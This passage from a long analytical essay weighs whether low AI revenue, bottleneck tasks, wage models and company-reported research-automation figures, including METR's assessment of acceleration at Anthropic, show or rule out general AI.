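A person might start with a 50 percent probability that AI is generally intelligent (G). If it is not, a quiet economy (E) is likely, with a probability of perhaps 95 percent. The other 5 percent allows for a narrow technology with large effects, as farm machinery had. If AI is generally intelligent, the probability of E depends on how fast firms would adopt it. A person who expects slow adoption might put it at 60 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or 0.63, and lowers the probability of G from 50 to 39 percent. A person who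 agrees with Patel might put it at 10 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.105 and lowers the probability of G to 9.5 percent.

The two people have looked at the same economy and started from the same odds. All of the difference between 39 and 9.5 percent comes from what they believe about diffusion. The starting probability matters as well:

| Probability of G before | After, if E has a 60% chance under G | After, if E has a 10% chance under G |
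|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 39% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 85% | 49% |

Someone who was 90 percent sure of general intelligence because of the recent proofs in mathematics, and who expected it to spread slowly through the economy, would barely change their mind.

The lack of a visible economic effect is also stronger evidence against general intelligence the longer a system has been on sale. Suppose that a general intelligence has an even chance of producing a visible effect in any one year. The chance that it has produced none is 84 percent after three months but 12.5 percent after three years. If the probability of G starts at 50 percent, three months without a visible effect lower it only to 47 percent, while three years lower it to 12 percent. If the even chance applies to each decade instead, three years lower it only to 46 percent. The argument therefore counts more heavily against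 GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, than against a model that customers have had for a few weeks, and it has almost no force against an unreleased model.

Low revenue, weak productivity growth and calm employment overlap as evidence. If slow adoption keeps a general intelligence from showing up in one of these statistics, it probably keeps it from showing up in the others too, so the other two add much less after accounting for low revenue. Counting all three as separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake. It would mean applying the ratio of 0.63 three times, which gives 0.25 and would reduce even odds to a probability of 20 percent.

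A person can also consistently treat a calm economy as weak evidence against general intelligence and an upheaval as strong evidence for it. On the slow-diffusion numbers, a large economic effect has a 40 percent chance if AI is generally intelligent and a 5 percent chance if it isn't, so seeing one would raise a 50 percent probability of general intelligence to 89 percent.

I would put my numbers between the two examples for a system that had been widely available for several years, and near the slow-diffusion example for the newest models.

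### AGI now and AGI soon

Patel's argument concerns existing systems and is much less informative about those that developers might build next year, because revenue can be low shortly before it becomes very high. Amodei's company had grown about tenfold a year when he spoke to Patel. If an industry's revenue grew at that rate until it reached $2 trillion, it would have been $20 billion two years earlier. An observer who saw $20 billion would be right that AGI had not arrived, but badly wrong to conclude that it must be decades away.

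In December 2025 Patel did think AGI was probably a decade or two away, but for other reasons. AI companies were paying for elaborate training on particular skills, such as building financial models in Excel. He argued that most of this spending would be pointless if their systems were about to learn on the job as people do. Amodei replied in the February interview that broad training produces general ability. An early language model trained largely on fiction performed badly on other text, and models began to generalise when developers trained them on a wide range of material from the internet. He expects training on many kinds of task to have the same result.

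A company's spending is an ambiguous guide to what it believes, because limited spending can reflect caution about bankruptcy as well as doubt about AGI. Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy more computing power if Amodei was so confident in his forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, agrees that the company's investment doesn't fully match the forecast, but notes that a firm growing tenfold a year can ruin itself by overestimating its growth.

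Patel changed his forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to equal or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics did most to change Patel's mind. He recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any high school competition problems in 2024. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 it solved one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He also cites METR's finding about Anthropic and data on AI use inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but none of his evidence is about AI's effect on the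 wider economy.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proof is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agrees, but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He argues that AI research needs them even less. Researchers mainly want to know whether a new method trains better models, and they can often measure that.

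In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI, but he now thinks a system with narrow but extraordinary skill might do so.

Patel has not changed his view of existing AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published 11 days after the new forecast, he said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. He said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. A person can therefore accept the whole argument from revenue and still expect AGI within a year or two.

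Scepticism about the near future does not depend on that argument either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the same outcome before 2029 more than a 50 percent chance. They disagree mainly about how far AI can speed up its own development, and AI companies' revenue in 2026 does little to settle that question.

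## Why output and capability can move apart

Slow adoption is only one reason very capable AI might barely affect economic statistics. Even if every firm used AI wherever it was profitable, total output would depend heavily on the work that AI still could not do.

### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is a necessary task that limits total output when other tasks get cheaper. A new house needs plans, foundations and wiring. If software draws perfect plans for free, a builder can spend the savings on more houses, but a shortage of electricians will still limit how many can be finished.

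Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below one, the tasks complement each other, and every one of them is essential. The formula is simplest when the elasticity is one half. If y₁ to yₙ are the amounts of n equally important tasks, output is

Y = n ÷ (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/yₙ)

With ten tasks and one unit of each, output is 10 ÷ 10, or 1. If AI makes five of the tasks free and unlimited in supply, their terms in the sum fall to zero and output only doubles, to 10 ÷ 5, or 2. In general, if a share s of tasks becomes free and workers stay in their current tasks, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s).

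The workers who stay on the free tasks no longer add anything. If they spread evenly over the other five, each of those tasks gets twice as much labour, and output rises to 10 ÷ 2.5, or 4. The general factor is then 1/(1 − s)².

| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times the old level | 1.23 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
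| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

Output in this example depends on how many tasks AI can do, and hardly at all on how well it does them. A free system that is barely good enough at half the tasks raises output about as much as one that surpasses every expert at the same half. The gains are also larger when most tasks are already automated. If workers stay put, automating the first 10 percent of tasks adds 11 percent to output, while going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it.

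The example ignores the cost of computing power, the time people may need to spend checking the AI's work, and the time an accountant would need to retrain as an electrician, all of which would make the factors smaller. It also ignores effects that would make them larger, since firms would invest in more machines and researchers would make discoveries faster.

The elasticity is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, prefer 0.3, partly because a review of earlier estimates found that average. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, use 0.5 but note that some estimates are above one. If half the tasks become free and workers do not move to other tasks, output rises by 35 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and eightfold at 0.75. At one or above, no task is essential and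 the gain has no limit. The bottleneck arguments below therefore assume an elasticity well below one.

### Jones's weak links

The economist Charles Jones calls bottleneck tasks "weak links". He and Christopher Tonetti calculated how much GDP would rise if AI did unlimited amounts of some kinds of work while everything else stayed the same. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of one half, infinite software would raise GDP by about 2 percent.

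They then let AI do all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. Output rises by 50 percent with an elasticity of one half, but only by about 19 percent with 0.3. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts, and nine years of such growth also add up to 19 percent. An AI that could do every remote job would count as generally intelligent under most definitions, yet its immediate effect on GDP might be no larger than that of an ordinary decade. (The calculation leaves displaced workers idle, so it is not a forecast.)

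Historical estimates give some support to the idea that the range of automated work matters more than how well machines do it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the sector's total factor productivity would have grown 87 percent less. With an elasticity of 0.1, it would still have grown 57 percent less. The weak point is the estimate of automated tasks, which Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and themselves call "heroic".

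Jones and Tonetti also simulated a future in which automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas and new ideas speed up automation. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In one version of the simulation, machines eventually do every task, in another, people always keep 3 percent of tasks, and a third lies in between. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so an economist could not tell from GDP during that time whether machines would ever be able to do everything.

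### Falling prices

Spending on an automated service can shrink as the technology behind it improves. For example, a service might make up 10 percent of the economy and have an elasticity of one half. If AI makes it a hundred times more abundant and nothing else changes, total output rises by 11 percent, but the price of the service falls so far that its share of spending drops from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. A second hundredfold improvement, though just as impressive technically, raises output by only another 0.1 percent.

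Official growth figures have the same property, because statisticians weight each product by roughly its share of current spending. If a service accounts for 0.1 percent of spending, doubling its quantity adds about 0.1 percentage points to growth.

Computers are the best real example. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though businesses use vastly more computing than they did in 2000. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) attributes this to weak links. A computer can invert a matrix at enormous speed, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

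GDP also misses benefits that nobody pays for. If someone writes a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, the will exists either way, but GDP is $500 lower until the money is spent on something else. Korinek and colleagues leave household use of AI out of their scenarios because it lies largely outside GDP. Quality improvements are also hard to count. A doctor who uses AI to reach the right diagnosis may charge the same fee as one who gets it wrong. Conversable Economist suggests that longer, healthier lives could matter more than anything AI does for output.

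### Wages after AGI

Employment and pay can also look healthy in an economy that has AGI. Restrepo assumes that AGI can do all valuable work and divides that work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, perhaps including live performance and hospitality, need not. As computing power grows, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

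Before AGI, production needs both computers and people, so more computing power makes labour more valuable. After AGI, computers can replace workers, so the contributions of the two are added together. A worker is then worth the computing power needed to replace them, and output grows at the same rate as computing power.

Suppose that everyone's combined work is equivalent to 10 units of computing power, and that each unit produces $1 trillion a year. For simplicity, suppose also that all work is bottleneck work.

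| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | $20 trillion | $10 trillion | 50% |
| 90 units | $100 trillion | $10 trillion | 10% |
| 990 units | $1,000 trillion | $10 trillion | 1% |

Everyone in the last row could still have a job at the same pay as in the first row. The sign of AGI is the collapse in labour's share of income, which appears only as computing power accumulates.

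Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before it, because otherwise some could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that the argument fails if workers in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for land or other scarce resources.

If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually even after AGI exists, because they reserve their chips for the most valuable uses. If chips are plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and wages jump up or down. A calm labour market could therefore mean either that AI is not very capable or that it is capable but chips are scarce.

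In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose from the move to full automation. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

Their other objections concern output. Rare minerals could limit growth however much computing power there is, and people shift their spending as they get richer, for example towards health care and education. Computing power may also stay too expensive. They cite the study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, in which people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

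Thompson and colleagues also point out that output could grow without limit before AI could do everything. Compute could hardly replace athletes, for instance, because spectators care about human effort, but an economy can grow without more athletes. They propose a looser definition of AGI, under which AI only has to do enough kinds of work for output to grow indefinitely. This is a reason not to use growth as a test of generality, since even limitless growth would be compatible with AI that lacked some human abilities.

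### Why people might keep their jobs

People can find work alongside a system that is better than they are at everything, because of comparative advantage. A person should do the work in which the AI's lead is smallest, which frees the AI for work in which its lead is larger.

In an hour on one chip, a hypothetical AI can write 20 reports or answer 10 customer calls. A person can write 1 report or answer 5 calls in an hour. Reports sell for $1 each, so an hour of the chip's time is worth $20. Answering five calls would take the AI half an hour, in which it could have written $10 worth of reports. An employer would therefore pay a person up to $10 an hour to answer calls, even though the AI answers them twice as fast.

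Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argues that less skilled workers' incomes have risen over the past three centuries even though population growth and trade have exposed them to competition from millions of more able people. He also argues that automation creates new tasks, because machines need people to build and supervise them, and cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things. He says labour has received 50 to 60 percent of income for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over nearly everything that workers did in 1800.

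But comparative advantage guarantees only that people have something useful to do, and the pay may not be enough to live on. If chips become so abundant that an hour on one costs $1, reports cost 5 cents and the person on the phone earns at most 50 cents an hour. Those 50 cents still buy ten reports, as $10 did before, but far less of anything that has not become cheaper, such as land.

This is roughly what happened to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but once engines were cheap, that work no longer covered the cost of their feed and the land to grow it on. In replies to readers, defenders of Tabarrok cite his follow-up argument that people differ from horses because they can use new technology, own the AI and spend the proceeds on one another's services. He accepts that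 none of this guarantees higher wages. One reader objected that the argument depends on doubts about how capable and cheap AI will become, not on comparative advantage. That seems right about wages. If people had abilities that AI lacked, scarcity would support their pay. Otherwise, their pay would depend on the price of chips and on what they owned.

New tasks protect people's jobs only while AI learns those tasks more slowly than people do. If a system could learn any job as fast as a person, it could take over new tasks as soon as they appeared. How quickly AI takes over new tasks would therefore be a better sign of general intelligence than the number of people in work.

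### False signs of progress

Economic totals can also rise or fall sharply without any gain in generality. An investment boom raises GDP whether or not the investment is worthwhile, as Furman's estimate for data centres illustrates. Computers' share of income rose during the boom until around 2000, then fell over the next two decades while the technology kept improving, so it was a poor guide to what computers could do.

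Narrow tools can have large effects, as farm machinery did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines of all kinds took over nearly half of all business tasks between 1950 and 2023, almost entirely without anything resembling general intelligence.

Job losses are particularly misleading, because a mediocre tool can cause more of them than an excellent one. Suppose a call centre pays its agents $20 an hour. An automated system that does the same work for $19 replaces them but saves the company so little that its prices and sales barely change. A system that costs $1 an hour replaces the same agents, but it also lets the company cut prices, win more business and hire people for other work, and customers spend what they save elsewhere. Restrepo similarly finds that wages can fall when automation raises productivity only slightly.

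Korinek and colleagues modelled three scenarios for the US up to 2030, in which AI raises GDP 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent above what it would otherwise have been. Almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. The researchers conclude that AI's muted effects so far are consistent with both modest change and the beginning of something extreme.

### When the signal becomes strong

Near-complete automation would remove most of these limits. In the unfinished essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham, an economist who has worked on AI, defines AGI as the ability to do every task that any person can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He imagines 100 million such AI workers, doubling every year. In the standard model he uses, labour receives two thirds of income, so doubling labour raises output by 59 percent (2 to the power of ⅔) without any new capital. Once capital grows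 too, output roughly doubles each year until land, energy or minerals run short. If people still preferred human teachers and therapists, some workers would keep their jobs, but the output of everything else would still grow extremely fast.

Cunningham answers the weak-links argument by saying that if human labour is still a bottleneck, AGI has not arrived. This follows from his definition of AGI, but not from one that covers only cognitive tasks. Even if a system could do all cognitive tasks, builders and nurses would still be bottlenecks until it had helped to develop good enough robots.

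Jones's model does not contradict Cunningham. In it, growth explodes once machines can do every task, but if people still do even 5 percent of tasks, output has a ceiling for any given amount of human labour and skill. The dispute is mostly about timing. In the fastest scenario from Jones's slides, where all machines improve as quickly as computers have, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by then because it expects automation to come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, contrasts Jones and Tonetti's result with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough.

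The production function gives a rough idea of when the signal would become strong. The table shows how many percentage points automation would add to annual growth if the automation took ten years. The lower figure in each range assumes that workers do not move to other tasks, and the higher figure assumes that they spread evenly over the remaining tasks.

| Share of people's current tasks that becomes free | Elasticity of 0.3 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
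|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 to 1.5 points | 1 to 2 points |
| 50% | 3 to 10 points | 7 to 15 points |
| 90% | 10 to 39 points | 26 to 58 points |

At 10 percent, the effect would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary productivity boom. At 50 percent, US growth would at least double, and nothing in the past 150 years would explain such a sustained rise. The effect is also unmistakable in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP grows 15 percent a year, workers receive 45 percent of income instead of 60, and almost a fifth of people in cognitive occupations are out of work.

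If AI did 50 percent of all work, that would be a strong economic signal but only moderate evidence of generality, because a large collection of specialised systems might do the same. That explanation becomes much less plausible at around 90 percent, because the additional jobs would include many small and unusual ones. Few companies would find it worthwhile to build a separate machine for each of these, so AI would probably have to learn them much as people do.

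## Automation of research inside AI companies

AI companies face fewer obstacles to using AI than almost any other employer. Their staff can use new models before customers do, know how the models work and can change them when they fail. AI research also requires no licence. If slow adoption hides AI's abilities in national statistics, it should hide much less of them inside AI companies.

A lack of substitution at these companies is therefore stronger evidence against general intelligence than a lack of disruption in the national economy. Someone who expects slow adoption might see a 60 percent chance of little economic disruption even if AI is generally intelligent. They could hardly see the same chance of a developer still depending on its researchers a year after building a system that could do all their work.

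Payrolls are no better a measure of automation inside AI companies than they are elsewhere. Anthropic kept hiring rapidly while Claude took over most of its coding, so figures about the work itself are more useful.

### Four measures of research automation

The companies and their outside evaluators use four measures:

- AI's share of the code is the proportion of new code that AI writes.
- The unaided completion rate is the proportion of research tasks given to AI that it finishes without human help.
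- AI's share of research leadership is the proportion of research work in which AI takes the lead and people supervise.
- The research speed-up is how much faster research as a whole advances than it would without AI.

AI can write more than 90 percent of a company's code while research hardly speeds up. Suppose a project takes 20 working days. The researcher spends four days writing code, six deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and ten waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. AI then writes 95 percent of the code, which cuts coding to one day, including the time the researcher spends checking it. The project now takes 17 days, so research is 18 percent faster. Even instant code would make it only 25 percent faster, because the experiments are a bottleneck task. An AI that wrote no code but recognised that half the experiments were pointless would save five days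 of waiting and make research 33 percent faster.

The volume of code can also grow much faster than research. A reader of Kwa's note on Anthropic's code pointed out that if researchers had spent half their time coding and each project needed a fixed amount of code, eliminating coding time would let them do twice as many projects and so at most double their code. Anthropic's code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, so its staff must have been writing longer code, or code they would not have bothered to write before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

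The share of research led by AI can rise without AI replacing any human labour. If a team keeps doing the same 100 hours of work and AI agents add 35 hours of experiments that nobody would have had time for, AI leads 26 percent of the total (35 ÷ 135).

### What the companies report

In June, Anthropic said Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September the share was over 90 percent. The company's stock-market filing reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, though nobody at Anthropic suggests that research has become 45 times faster.

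In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge how much they contributed. The 26 percent figure is therefore uncertain, but rating error alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise if the method stayed the same.

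Anthropic has also tested research judgment more directly by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

OpenAI's main figure is the share of research tasks its agents complete without help. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, the company estimated this share at 46 percent for staff-assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. In October, the share ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

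These percentages depend on which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers give agents only tasks they expect them to succeed at, the rate overstates how much of all research AI could do. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, in which case the rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the improvement.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). Like the agent hours at Anthropic, this figure is a poor measure of how much the agents get done.

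AI writes most of the code at Google DeepMind, but without an obvious speed-up in research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that the laboratory had found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The laboratory attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

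In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may be compatible. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory might need AI's help just to maintain its old pace. The situation may also have changed between them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

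The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29. Its staff conducted about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, headcounts, code statistics, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

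METR's published estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had climbed the index before and after October 2025. The scores after that date included three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. The result depends on the models and the method of analysis:

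| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

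METR's overall judgment applies only to tasks with clear specifications. Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, so it made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

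Most of this help came from AI assisting researchers. METR heard that fully autonomous contributions were still secondary, though it saw signs that they would soon matter more. It found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

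Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him defending the removal because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

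The most dramatic numbers came from informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, in which employees estimated on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and framing, among other problems. METR's own trials had shown that developers judge their time savings badly.

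### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI improves through better algorithms and through more training compute. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress, and AI speeds up only the algorithms. Overall progress doubles when

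2 = ½ + ½ × a

so a, the speed-up in algorithmic progress, has to be 3. If algorithms contribute two thirds, a is 2.5.

Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that algorithmic progress depends on the square root of their product. With the same computing power, tripling algorithmic progress then takes nine times as much effective labour. Because the size and causes of the acceleration are uncertain, Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed by now may be about tenfold.

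A tenfold speed-up in this sense would require each researcher to think, read, write and do everything else ten times as fast, which is a larger gain than having ten times as many employees. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described even a fourfold speed-up of this kind as very unlikely for Claude Mythos, a model more powerful than Opus.

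Cotra notes that ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. If overall progress sped up by a factor of 1.4, as in the estimate that includes other companies' models, the first step gives 1.8 instead of 3 and the second gives about 3.2 instead of 9. The tenfold figure is what the model requires if AI doubled the pace of progress, so it is not independent evidence that AI did.

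### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic may only have caught up with a speed-up that OpenAI went through earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's progress did not roughly double in speed until late 2025. Large-scale training in reasoning might explain both changes.

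METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that AI is the main cause today, since hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. OpenAI's history weakens this argument, because its faster pace also lasted without much help from AI agents. METR may have a good answer to this objection in the evidence that Anthropic removed.

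Model size is another possible cause of the acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's data and found that they also fit well with a one-off jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models have improved unusually fast, but the evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration is weaker and depends largely on trusting METR's judgment.

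### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts five days after METR published its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all of the group's forecasters say AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest timeline gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. The group now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

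An estimate of how much AI speeds up research affects a forecast partly by shortening the time needed to make a given amount of progress. If an automated researcher were three years away at the old pace, it would be about 28 months away at 1.3 times that pace, 18 months away at twice that pace, and 12 months away at three times.

Second, the pace may keep rising as the models improve. Suppose the first of those three years of progress happens at twice the old pace, the second at three times and the third at four times. They would then take six, four and three months, or 13 months in total. A forecaster who expects the pace to keep rising will put much more weight on the first signs of a speed-up than one who expects it to level off.

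The three-year distance has to come from a judgment about which abilities AI researchers need and which of them AI still lacks, because neither calculation establishes it. Nobody knows what score on METR's index corresponds to an automated researcher. Extrapolating the share of research that Claude leads has the same weakness. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that, if the trend continued, Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year, but the last tasks may be much harder than the first.

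### Companies that grade themselves

Most of these figures come from companies that sell AI. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set and defined its own goal for September, then measured and published the result itself. OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR reviewed its data, and investors might pay more for a company whose product seems to be improving itself.

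But Anthropic had a reason to report a low figure. It has set a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress, and it plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development by the time it reaches that point. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

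According to the same article, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. That makes METR a better judge than the companies, but Anthropic still chose what to give METR and what the public could read. METR's staff also had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not trying to confirm an existing belief.

### From research to other work

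Coding is unusually easy to check because a program passes or fails its tests within minutes, so developers can train AI on millions of examples at little expense. METR's index also favours tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on other work. Even in programming, passing the tests is not always enough. In March, METR's *Notes* summarised a study in which maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the code changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed automated tests.

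As Patel argues, AI research shares some of this advantage because its results are often measurable. This supports the case that AI will speed up its own development, because developers may be able to train AI to do research. It also weakens the case that success at research shows general intelligence, because in some other jobs, such as teaching, people cannot test a thousand versions of their work overnight and keep the best one.

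Defenders of the broader interpretation can reply that, besides coding, a researcher has to plan, notice when a result makes no sense and decide what to try next. Claude has improved at choosing the next step, and all these skills would be useful in many occupations. But OpenAI's agents were three times as successful at one kind of work as at another within a single company, so their skills may not carry over to nursing administration or law.

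AI companies try hard to use whatever their systems can do, so the work AI does there is probably close to the work it could do. This makes research automation better evidence of what AI can do than national employment figures, but only for a narrow range of work. The 46 percent completion rate suggests that AI can do a substantial amount of research alone but cannot yet replace the researchers.

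Evidence that AI's abilities are broad has to come from work that is harder to check. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than eightfold in the same year that METR found Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Even allowing for the extra time and better software the agents were given, AI made large gains that year in work such as design and video, where success depends on whether a client would accept the result.

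## Economic growth as a warning of advanced AI

Many forecasters describe the arrival of advanced AI in terms of economic growth, expecting it to multiply the current growth rate of world output, about 3 percent a year. If growth sped up early enough, governments could take it as a warning that such AI was close, and they would have that warning from statistical offices instead of AI companies.

### Definitions and tests based on growth

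Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, called this the standard definition at the time. Growth would rise from 3 to 30 percent a year, and the economy would double in under three years. Because the definition concerns potential growth, a system could qualify while actual growth stayed at 3 percent. Forecasters can therefore use the definition to specify what they are predicting, but not as a warning.

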